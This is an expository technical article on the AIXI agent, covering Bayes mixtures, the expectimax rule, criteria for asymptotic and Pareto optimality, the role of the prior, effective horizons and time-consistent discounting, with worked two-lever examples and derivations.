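# Long-run optimality of AIXI in episodic and ergodic environments, and the role of discounting

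## The Bayesian agent and the environments it may face

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of an idealised reinforcement-learning agent. A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an unknown environment and learns from numerical rewards. AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could describe, and it gives the simpler ones more weight. It revises the weights as evidence comes in, and at each moment it takes the action with the highest expected reward under the weighted average. No computer can run AIXI, but it serves as a theoretical standard.

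Such an agent's initial ignorance may do lasting harm, or the agent may eventually act as well as one that knew the environment from the first step. The outcome depends on which environments the agent considers and how much it cares about the distant future. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that the agent eventually acts as well if it considers only ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy keeps returning to every state, and looks further and further ahead as time goes on. This result does not cover AIXI, which considers all computable environments, including some in which a mistake can never be undone.

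### Actions, percepts and histories

Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ lists everything the agent did and received before step $t$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

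A policy $\pi$ assigns to every history a probability distribution over the next action. An environment $\nu$ assigns to every history and subsequent action a probability distribution over the next percept. The true environment, $\mu$, is the one the agent is in. Given a policy and an environment, the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of all its actions and percepts, each conditional on what came before it.

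The definition allows observations and rewards to depend on events arbitrarily far in the past. For example, a slot machine may pay out at step 1,000 only if the agent left it alone at step 3. Most work on reinforcement learning makes the much stronger assumption that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next observation and reward depend only on the current state and action. A learner in an MDP can often return to a state, try a different action and compare the results. But if the whole history counts as the state, each state occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime, as Hutter notes in the course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. General environments may also contain traps, situations with low reward from which no policy can escape.

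### The Bayes mixture

Since the agent does not know $\mu$, it works with a countable environment class $\mathcal M$ and a prior weight $w(\nu) > 0$ for each environment in it. One may read the weight as the agent's initial degree of belief that $\nu$ is the true environment. The Bayes mixture $\xi$ is the weighted average:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

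Here $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability that $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1,\ldots,e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1,\ldots,a_t$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, and the mixture assigns probabilities only to percepts.

Experience changes the weights by Bayes' rule. After the history $h_{<t}$, the posterior weight of $\nu$ is

$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}.$$

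*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives the update in step-by-step form. The agent multiplies the current weight of each environment $\nu$ by the new percept's probability under $\nu$ and divides by its probability under the mixture. An environment therefore gains weight when the percept was more probable under it than under the mixture.

For example, an agent faces two levers, and its class contains two environments, Fair and Generous. In both, the left lever always yields a reward of 0.7. The right lever yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in Fair and 0.9 in Generous, and otherwise yields 0. The prior weights are 0.8 for Fair and 0.2 for Generous. The agent pulls the right lever and receives a 1.

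| Environment | Weight before | Probability of a 1 | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Generous | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The products add up to 0.58, which is the mixture's probability of this reward, and dividing each product by 0.58 gives the new weights. If the lever had given no reward, the weight of Generous would have dropped to about 0.05. Pulling the left lever changes neither weight, because both environments assign the same probabilities to its results.

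### Value and the expectimax rule

An infinite sum of rewards may diverge, so the agent weighs rewards by a discount function, a fixed sequence of non-negative weights $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\ldots$ with a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \ldots$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ onwards. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$ is

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb E^\pi_\nu\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right]$$

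as long as $\Gamma_t$ is positive, and 0 otherwise. If the weights halve at every step, for instance, and the rewards to come are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the value is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, or 2/3.

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. This does not affect which policy is best, but it matters for statements about the long run. Without it, as Hutter points out, future values would shrink to zero in every environment under every policy, so even the worst policy would appear to catch up with the best. The weight $\gamma_k$ depends only on $k$, not on the current step. The relative importance of two future rewards therefore stays the same, and the agent has no reason to abandon a plan merely because time has passed. The effective horizon, which is how far ahead most of the remaining weight reaches, depends on the discount function.

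The optimal value $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value that any policy attains in $\nu$. To calculate it, one considers each action available now and averages over the percepts that might follow. For each of those percepts one picks the best next action, averages again, and continues in this way into the future. This alternation of maxima and averages is the expectimax rule:

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) = \lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\left(\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k r_k\right)\prod_{i=t}^{m}\nu(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i).$$

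The order of the operations is essential because each action may depend on the percepts before it but not on those after it.

The Bayes agent is the policy that applies this rule with the mixture $\xi$ in place of $\nu$. The factor $\xi(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i)$ in the product then uses the posterior weights that the agent would hold after the imagined history $h_{<i}$. The agent therefore takes account of what it would learn along the way when it plans. It will give up some reward now if it expects the information to bring enough reward later, so it needs no separate bonus for exploring. Leike stresses that the Bayes agent explores where exploration is Bayes-optimal, but that in general environment classes it does not explore completely.

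For any fixed policy, the value in the mixture is simply the average of its values in the individual environments under the posterior weights:

$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M} w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

Optimal values satisfy only an inequality: $V^*_\xi$ is at most the weighted average of the $V^*_\nu$, because an agent that knew which environment it was in could choose a different policy for each, while the Bayes agent has to choose one policy for all of them. In the two-lever example, the optimal value is 0.7 in Fair (always pull left) and 0.9 in Generous (always pull right), which averages to 0.74 under the prior. Pulling left forever guarantees 0.7, so the Bayes agent's value in the mixture lies between 0.7 and 0.74, depending on the discount function.

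### AIXI

All of this works for any countable class and any positive prior. AIXI is the special case in which the class contains all computable environments and the weight of each is

$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$ on a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer able to run any program. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of its weight. (Strictly, the class consists of environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and these may sum to less than one.)

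Hutter restricts the class to computable environments because including every environment leads at best to negative results, whereas assuming that the world has some computable structure gives the agent something to learn. The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts sequences by weighing all programs that could have produced them. AIXI combines this theory with the expectimax rule. The weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, which remains open.

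Definitions of AIXI vary. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines it as the optimal policy for the mixture over any countable class. Leike uses the name only for the universal class with the simplicity prior. This narrower definition is safer here, because a theorem about a Bayes agent with a small, well-behaved class need not hold for the agent with the universal class.

AIXI is incomputable. Leike proved that it is not even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's actions. There are, however, limit computable policies whose value in the mixture is within any chosen margin of AIXI's. AIXI still serves as a benchmark. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat it as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, in the specific sense that no agent has a higher expected reward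 on average over all computable environments under the simplicity weights. AIXI has this property by construction, but the property implies little about how well AIXI does in a particular environment, especially a complicated one with a tiny weight.

### Standing assumptions

The theory assumes throughout that the true environment belongs to the class. This assumption is weak for the class of all computable environments, and Leike notes in support that current physical theories are computable. It is strong for a class of ergodic MDPs because it rules out traps.

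Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any other bounded range would work, because rescaling or shifting the rewards does not change the optimal policies as long as the environment's probabilities sum to one. Every environment has a deterministic optimal policy because the sets of actions and percepts are finite, rewards are bounded, and the discount function has a finite sum.

The agent is also separate from its environment and affects it only through actions. This is accurate for a chess program but less so for a robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts on. No computable environment can contain an incomputable agent, so AIXI's environment class excludes environments that contain AIXI or other agents like it, as Genewein and colleagues observe. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) drop the separation and study agents that predict their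 own actions as well as their percepts. The classical theorems on long-run optimality concern agents that are separate from their environments.

### What the agent learns, and what it does not

Under these assumptions the mixture becomes a reliable guide to the policy that the agent follows. For every environment $\mu$ in the class and every policy $\pi$,

$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

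with probability one when $\pi$ generates the history in $\mu$. Leike derives this in a few steps. The mixture contains $\mu$ with weight $w(\mu)$, so it gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times the event's true probability, and nothing that can really happen has probability zero under the mixture. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 then implies that the predictions of $\xi$ and $\mu$ about the entire future, under the policy $\pi$, draw together until the largest difference over all events vanishes. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so two values cannot differ by more than the predictions do. The argument needs no return to earlier states and no stable frequencies, and it holds for AIXI as much as for any other Bayes agent.

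This is on-policy learning, in which the agent learns to predict the results of its own actions. The theorem does not guarantee off-policy learning, in which the agent would also learn to predict the results of other policies, because an action the agent never takes produces no evidence.

In the two-lever example, suppose that Generous is the true environment and that the discount function always puts nearly all the remaining weight on the next reward. Under the prior weights, the expected reward is 0.58 for the right lever and 0.7 for the left, so the agent pulls left. It learns nothing from the reward of 0.7, so the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 and it pulls left at every later step. The agent predicts its own value exactly from the start, but it keeps a weight of 0.8 on a false environment and earns 0.7 per step forever when it could earn 0.9. It could correct this only by pulling the right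 lever, which it will do only if its discount function gives the possible later gain enough weight to make up for the expected immediate loss of 0.12.

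## What it means to become optimal in the long run

If Generous is the true environment, an agent that always pulls the left lever falls short of the optimum by 0.2 at every step. In general, the gap after the history $h_{<t}$ is

$$g_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}),$$

the value of the best policy for the true environment $\mu$ minus the value of the agent's own policy $\pi$. Both values lie between 0 and 1, so the gap does too. No policy can have a gap of zero from the first step in every environment, since the right first move is to pull left in Fair and right in Generous. It is more reasonable to ask that the gap shrink to zero as the agent learns. The literature contains several versions of this demand, which differ in the histories they cover, in the kind of convergence, and in whether they discount rewards.

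### Convergence on the agent's own history

Four criteria concern the history that $\pi$ itself generates in $\mu$. Each must hold for every $\mu$ in the environment class.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | $g_t \to 0$ with probability one |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | $\mathbb E[g_t] \to 0$ |
| Asymptotic optimality in probability | for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that $g_t > \varepsilon$ goes to 0 |
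| Weak asymptotic optimality | $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} g_k \to 0$ with probability one |

Lattimore and Hutter defined the strong and weak versions for deterministic environments in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). An agent that meets the strong version must eventually stop any exploration that noticeably reduces its value. The weak version lets the agent explore forever, but less and less often. Lattimore and Hutter chose an average because they believe that an agent cannot learn the true environment without making some serious errors. They considered stricter limits, such as allowing fewer than about $\log n$ serious errors in $n$ steps, but settled on the weakest requirement of this form that still made sense to them.

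Strong asymptotic optimality implies the other three criteria. If a sequence goes to zero, so do its running averages, which gives the weak version. Since the gaps never exceed 1, convergence with probability one also implies convergence of the expected gap. The in-mean and in-probability versions are equivalent, because for every $\varepsilon > 0$

$$\varepsilon\,P(g_t > \varepsilon) \;\le\; \mathbb E[g_t] \;\le\; \varepsilon + P(g_t > \varepsilon).$$

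If the expected gap vanishes, the left inequality forces the probability to vanish, and the right inequality gives the converse.

Weak asymptotic optimality does not imply the strong version. For example, the gap could be 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at all other steps. It returns to 1 infinitely often, so it does not converge. But it is 1 at only 10 of the first 1,000 steps and 20 of the first million, so the average gap goes to zero. The sequence is deterministic, so the expected gap equals the gap and the in-mean version fails as well.

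A gap can jump between 1 and 0 in this way only if nearly all the remaining discount weight falls on the next reward. Leike gives an example with geometric discounting, where each weight is a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. One lever always gives a reward of 0, another always gives 1, and the policy pulls the first lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At each of these steps the gap is at least $1-\gamma$, so the policy is not strongly asymptotically optimal. The steps just before a mistake also have positive gaps, because the coming mistake lowers the policy's value there. But each mistake adds at most 1 to the sum of all gaps, and the mistakes become increasingly rare, so the average gap goes to zero.

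Asymptotic optimality in mean does not imply the weak version either. Divide time into blocks, with block $k$ running from step $2^k$ to step $2^{k+1}-1$. At the start of block $k$, a short-sighted agent chooses, with probability $1/k$ and independently of its earlier choices, to pull the bad lever for the whole block. The probability of a bad step goes to zero, and so does the expected gap. But the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \ldots$ diverges, so with probability one there are infinitely many bad blocks. Each block is longer than all the earlier ones together, so at the end of every bad block the agent has pulled the bad lever in more than half of all steps so far, and the average gap does not go to zero.

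So neither the weak version nor the in-mean version implies the other, and both permit infinitely many bad mistakes. According to Leike, the in-mean version requires the probability of a bad mistake to go to zero, while the weak version requires the fraction of time spent on bad mistakes to go to zero.

None of the four criteria limits how long the agent may take to become optimal, so an asymptotically optimal agent may perform badly for any finite length of time. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee would set a limit. For any chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, it specifies a step after which, with probability greater than $1-\delta$, every gap stays below $\varepsilon$. Leike thinks concrete guarantees of this kind are probably impossible for very large environment classes.

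### Histories that the agent did not produce

Hutter's term "self-optimizing" covers more histories. A policy $\pi$ is self-optimizing for discounted value if, for every environment $\nu$ in the class and every policy $\pi'$,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability one when $\pi'$ generates the history in $\nu$. Here $\pi'$ has acted up to step $t$, and $\pi$ takes over from there. Hutter expresses this by allowing the past actions to be arbitrary. He also applies the term to a sequence of policies, in which the $t$-th policy is the one that takes over at step $t$.

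Setting $\pi' = \pi$ shows that a self-optimizing policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. The converse fails even in a class of two environments. Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of 0.7, while the right lever always gives 0.5 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. A policy that pulls right once and then always pulls the better lever has a gap of zero from step 2 on, so it is strongly asymptotically optimal.

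But suppose another policy has been in control and has only pulled left. Then the history, however long, contains no information about the right lever. When $\pi$ takes over, it loses 0.2 on the next reward in the first environment if it pulls right, or in the second if it pulls left. When the discount weights halve at every step, the next reward carries half the remaining weight, so the gap is at least 0.1 in one of the two environments. If $\pi$ chooses at random, the two gaps still add up to at least 0.1. This is true at every step, so under this discount function no policy is self-optimizing for the class. The loss would be negligible only if the next reward carried a negligible share of the remaining weight.

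Lattimore and Hutter call the self-optimizing property substantially stronger than strong asymptotic optimality. They also define a weak self-optimizing property, which requires only the average gap to vanish but, like the original property, must hold on every history. Their weakly asymptotically optimal agent lacks this weaker property, and they argue that no modification could provide it, because the agent has to choose its own actions to learn.

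A policy can also do well on another policy's history and badly on its own. The short-sighted Bayes agent with the levers Fair and Generous is an example. Given a history in which someone else pulled the right lever a thousand times in Generous, it would be almost certain that it was in Generous and would pull right. Acting on its own, it only ever pulls left. Leike reports that Hutter's main theorem on self-optimizing policies has caused great confusion because its statement in his 2005 book is not explicit about how the histories arise.

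### Average reward over a lifetime

Hutter uses "self-optimizing" in a second sense, without discounting. The agent has a lifetime of $m$ steps, all of which count equally, and its average value in $\nu$ is

$$\bar V^{\pi}_{\nu,m} = \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb E^\pi_\nu[r_1 + \ldots + r_m].$$

Write $\bar V^*_{\nu,m}$ for the highest average value that any policy attains. A sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$, one for each lifetime, is self-optimizing for average reward if

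$$\bar V^*_{\nu,m} - \bar V^{\pi_m}_{\nu,m} \to 0 \quad\text{as } m \to \infty$$

for every $\nu$ in the class.

The limit here compares agents with longer and longer lifetimes rather than following one agent through time. For example, an agent with a lifetime of 1,000 steps might use the first 100 to test the levers, and an agent with a lifetime of a million steps might use the first 10,000. The second agent tests each lever far more thoroughly but uses only 1% of its lifetime to do so, compared with 10% for the first. Hutter considers it a weakness that the criterion does not describe how a single policy improves as it ages. It cannot do so with a fixed lifetime, because the current step can never exceed $m$. He introduced the discounted version to remove this limitation.

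### Past losses do not count

The average-reward criterion compares the agent with the best policy from the first step, while all the discounted criteria compare it with the best policy from its present history. The choice of baseline matters a lot when a mistake is permanent.

Suppose a warehouse robot can earn 0.9 per step by working carefully. At step 10 it drives down a stairwell, and from then on it receives 0.1 per step whatever it does. Before the fall, its gap may be as large as 0.8. After the fall, the best policy from the present history also earns 0.1 per step, so the gap stays at zero. The robot therefore meets all four criteria for convergence on its own history in this environment. But it fails the average-reward criterion, because its average reward approaches 0.1 when it could have approached 0.9. It also fails on regret, which counts all the reward lost since the first step.

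Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that their definitions count an agent as optimal even if it actively led itself into a terrible state from which it cannot escape. They see no way for learning algorithms to avoid this problem in environments with permanent mistakes, and note that it also affects PAC guarantees for arbitrary finite MDPs. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) go further and doubt whether weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion at all. An agent can achieve it by steering into traps, where the optimal policy is simple because nothing the agent does makes much difference.

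The discounted self-optimizing property is only a partial remedy. It requires near-optimal decisions on every sufficiently late history, including those in which the robot is still at the top of the stairs, but it does not restrict what the robot does at step 10.

### Pareto optimality

Other criteria evaluate a policy $\pi$ by its value $V^\pi_\nu$ at the first step, across all environments $\nu$ in the class. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy has at least as high a value in every environment of the class and a strictly higher value in at least one. A Pareto optimal policy need not learn anything. With the levers of Fair and Generous, always pulling left is Pareto optimal, because any policy that does better in Generous must sometimes pull right and therefore does worse in Fair.

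Hutter proved that the Bayes agent is Pareto optimal for every class and every positive prior. Suppose that some policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as the Bayes agent $\pi_\xi$ in every environment and better in one. Since every prior weight is positive, $\tilde\pi$ would also have a higher weighted average. The weighted average of a policy's values is its value in the mixture $\xi$, so

$$V^{\tilde\pi}_\xi = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu) V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu \;>\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu) V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu = V^{\pi_\xi}_\xi = V^*_\xi \;\ge\; V^{\tilde\pi}_\xi.$$

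The last step holds because no policy's value in the mixture exceeds the optimal value. A number cannot be greater than itself, so $\tilde\pi$ does not exist.

The proof covers AIXI, but Leike and Hutter showed that in AIXI's environment class the property is worthless, because every policy has it. Suppose that $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ in every computable environment and better in one. Then the following steps lead to a contradiction:

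1. The two policies must disagree somewhere. There is a history $h'$ that both can reach and after which they choose different actions, with some discount weight still to come.
2. Construct an environment that first reproduces the percepts of $h'$. If the agent's next action is the one that $\pi$ chooses, the environment pays 1 forever. After any other action it pays 0 forever.
3. In this environment $\pi$ has a higher value than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption.

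Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", since they reward $\pi$ and punish its rivals. The program for such an environment needs to store only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not. Leike later extended the theorem to policies that choose actions at random, by finding an action that $\pi$ takes with higher probability than $\tilde\pi$. The environment also has only finitely many states, although the agent cannot always observe which one it is in. The result therefore holds for classes much smaller than AIXI's.

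In a small class of environments, Pareto optimality can exclude some policies. If a third lever gives a reward of 0.1 in both Fair and Generous, a policy that always pulls it is not Pareto optimal, because the left lever is better in both. But the class of all computable environments also contains environments in which any departure from this policy leads to less reward. Suppose another policy first pulls a different lever at step 5, after a particular series of percepts. Some environment in the class produces exactly those percepts, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent pulls the third lever at step 5 and 0 forever if it does not. Such an environment exists for every point at which another policy might depart, so no other policy can do at least as well in every environment and better in some. Hutter's theorem is still true, but it gives AIXI no advantage over a policy that always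 repeats the same action.

### Bayes optimality and the prior

Hutter also proved a more demanding property, which takes the weights into account. A policy $\pi$ is balanced Pareto optimal if, for every policy $\tilde\pi$,

$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\left(V^\pi_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\right) \ge 0.$$

A rival may do better than the Bayes agent in some environments, but its weighted gains cannot exceed its weighted losses. With weights of 0.8 for Fair and 0.2 for Generous, a rival that does worse by 0.01 in Fair can do better by at most 0.04 in Generous. Under AIXI's simplicity prior, the possible gain is much larger when the rival does worse in a simple environment and better in a complex one.

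The sum equals $V^\pi_\xi - V^{\tilde\pi}_\xi$, so a balanced Pareto optimal policy is one with the highest possible value in the mixture at the first step. Such a policy is Bayes optimal from the start, as the Bayes agent is by definition. A policy's value in AIXI's mixture at the first step is also called its Legg-Hutter intelligence, a proposed measure of how intelligent an agent is.

All of these properties depend on the prior. A short-sighted agent with weights of 0.8 for Fair and 0.2 for Generous pulls left. If the weights are swapped, the expected reward of the right lever is 0.82 and the agent pulls right. Each agent is Bayes optimal under its own prior but not under the other's.

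The choice of prior can greatly affect how well AIXI performs, even though its prior gives weight to every computable environment. When predicting deterministic computable sequences, changing the universal Turing machine that defines the weights changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable protection. Let $a$ be the first action that AIXI takes under its original prior. Some computable environment gives reward 0 forever if the agent starts with $a$ and reward 1 forever otherwise. A new prior can give this environment a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and divide the remaining $\varepsilon$ among all environments in their original proportions. This prior still covers every computable environment, but under it the original AIXI scores at most $\varepsilon$, while any policy with a different first action scores at least $1-\varepsilon$.

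The prior can also give almost any behaviour a high intelligence score. For each computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which AIXI imitates that policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above a chosen threshold. This prior puts most of its weight on the hypothesis that any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI therefore follows the policy and never collects evidence against the hypothesis. Under a suitable prior of this kind, even doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

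Asymptotic optimality compares values only in the true environment, so choosing a more favourable prior cannot make a failing policy pass. For this reason, Leike concludes that it is the only criterion he examines that is both nontrivial and objective in general environments.

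## Discounting, the effective horizon and two ways to lengthen it

Whether a policy is asymptotically optimal depends on the discount function but not on the prior. Under geometric discounting, the policy that pulls the lever with reward 0 only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not strongly asymptotically optimal. If step $t$ has weight $t^{-2}$ instead, the policy's value when it makes a mistake at step $t$ is about $1.3/t$ below the optimal value. This gap goes to zero because a single late step carries a negligible share of the remaining weight.

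### The effective horizon

For a fraction $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, Leike defines the effective horizon at step $t$ as

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{h : \Gamma_{t+h}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Here $\Gamma_{t+h}$ is the weight remaining after $h$ more steps. The next $H_t(\varepsilon)$ steps therefore carry at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the current remaining weight. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that ignores everything beyond this horizon misjudges any policy's value by at most $\varepsilon$.

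The simplest case is a finite lifetime. Every step up to step $m$ has weight 1 and every later step has weight 0, so $\Gamma_t = m-t+1$. After $h$ more steps, a weight of $m-t+1-h$ remains. The remaining share falls to $\varepsilon$ when $h = (1-\varepsilon)(m-t+1)$, so the effective horizon shrinks as $t$ increases.

Under geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ and $\Gamma_t = \gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. The ratio $\Gamma_{t+h}/\Gamma_t$ is $\gamma^h$, which does not depend on $t$. It falls to $\varepsilon$ at $h = \ln\varepsilon/\ln\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is 298.07, so the effective horizon is 299 steps at every $t$.

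Power discounting uses $\gamma_t = t^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$. An integral approximates the sum of the remaining weights and gives $\Gamma_t \approx t^{1-\beta}/(\beta-1)$. The ratio is then about $(1+h/t)^{1-\beta}$, and solving for $h$ gives

$$H_t(\varepsilon) \approx \left(\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta-1)} - 1\right)t.$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the horizon is about $19t$, in proportion to the agent's age.

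Subgeometric discounting, with $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, lies between the geometric and power functions. The integral of these weights from $t$ onwards is $2e^{-\sqrt t}$, so the remaining share falls to $\varepsilon$ when $\sqrt{t+h} - \sqrt t = \ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Moving $\sqrt t$ to the right and squaring gives

$$H_t(\varepsilon) \approx 2\sqrt t\,\ln(1/\varepsilon) + (\ln\varepsilon)^2.$$

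The corresponding entry in Leike's table of horizons omits the factor 2 in the first term, apparently by mistake. At $t = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the entry gives 39 steps instead of 69.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) adds a discount function whose horizon grows much faster, $\gamma_t = 1/(t\ln^2 t)$ for $t \ge 2$. The weight remaining at step $t$ is about $1/\ln t$, so the share of it left after $h$ more steps falls to $\varepsilon$ when $\ln(t+h)$ is about $\ln t/\varepsilon$, or $t+h$ is about $t^{1/\varepsilon}$.

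The table compares the five functions for $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

| Discount function | Weight of step $t$ | Horizon at step 100 | Horizon at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime of 10,000 steps | 1 up to step 10,000, then 0 | 9,406 | 1 |
| Geometric | $0.99^t$ | 299 | 299 |
| Subgeometric | $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | about 69 | about 608 |
| Power | $t^{-2}$ | about 1,900 | about 190,000 |
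| Near-harmonic | $1/(t\ln^2 t)$ | about $10^{40}$ | about $10^{80}$ |

The subgeometric horizon grows without bound but falls behind the agent's age, from 69% of it at step 100 to 6% at step 10,000.

Hutter objects to geometric discounting because every bounded horizon is too short for some task. A horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. He finds power discounting appealing because it doesn't require choosing a time scale in advance, and because it seems to resemble human planning, since people aged $k$ years do not usually plan for more than perhaps the next $k$ years.

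### When the horizon grows without bound

The effective horizon grows without bound if the ratio of successive weights, $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$, tends to 1. Hutter uses this condition in his theorem on ergodic MDPs, where the growing horizon makes the reward lost during a long exploration phase negligible.

The test works because, if the ratio tends to 1, then for any fixed number $N$ the next $N$ weights are all nearly equal to $\gamma_t$ at late enough steps. For a fixed $n$ much smaller than $N$, the next $n$ steps then carry a total weight of about $n\gamma_t$, while the remaining weight $\Gamma_t$ is at least about $N\gamma_t$, so their share is at most about $n/N$. Since $N$ can be arbitrarily large, this share goes to zero as $t$ grows. For any $\varepsilon$ below 1, more than $\varepsilon$ of the weight eventually lies beyond the next $n$ steps, so $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is greater than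 $n$.

The function $t^{-2}$ satisfies the condition because $t^2/(t+1)^2$ tends to 1, but the geometric function does not because its ratio is always $\gamma$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Halving every second weight of $t^{-2}$ makes the ratio alternate between about 1/2 and 2, but the horizon still grows in proportion to $t$.

### Choosing once or choosing again at every step

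There are two ways to make an agent look further ahead as it ages. The first is to fix a single discount function, such as $t^{-2}$, whose effective horizon grows. The second is to have the agent replan at every step with a longer horizon, or with a geometric discount factor closer to 1. Both can produce the same sequence of horizons, but they may lead to very different behaviour.

AIXI originally followed the second procedure. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 paper in which Hutter introduced AIXI, the agent at step $k$ maximises the expected sum of rewards up to a step $m_k$. Apart from the prior and the sets of actions and percepts, $m_k$ is the only significant choice the definition leaves open. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, this choice may matter little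 as long as $m_k$ is large and easy to describe, for instance $2^{2^{16}}$ at every step, or it may turn out to be a central problem.

An agent that replans with a moving horizon can change the relative weight it gives to two future rewards, unlike an agent with a fixed discount function. For example, it may give the rewards of steps 500 and 600 equal weight today although it ignored the second one yesterday. It may then abandon yesterday's plan without having learned anything new.

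### Time consistency

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, determine exactly when this can happen. They let the agent use a different list of weights at every step and write $d^k_t$ for the weight that it gives, at step $k$, to the reward of step $t$. The weights are time consistent if, in every environment and after every history, the agent's earlier and current weights recommend the same actions. Their theorem states that this holds if and only if for each $k$ there is a number $\alpha_k$ with

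$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\,d^1_t \quad\text{for all } t \ge k.$$

In other words, the agent may rescale all its future weights together as it ages, but it may not change their proportions. (The factor $\alpha_k$ has to be positive, because every list must give positive weight to some future step.)

One direction is immediate, since multiplying all values by the same positive number does not change which policy has the highest value. For the other direction, suppose the proportions change. At step 1 the agent weights a reward at step 20 by 0.8 relative to one at step 10, but by step 10 this relative weight has dropped to 0.6. At step 10 the agent must choose between a reward of 0.7 at once and a reward of 1 at step 20. At step 1 it plans to wait, because 0.8 is more than 0.7. When it reaches step 10, the later reward is worth only 0.6 to it, so it takes the 0.7. Whenever a proportion changes, some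 pair of rewards produces such a reversal.

Many people reverse their preferences in a similar way. They prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have 100 dollars today than 110 tomorrow. Economists often model such preferences with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $n$ steps away the weight $1/(1+\kappa n)$ for some $\kappa > 0$.

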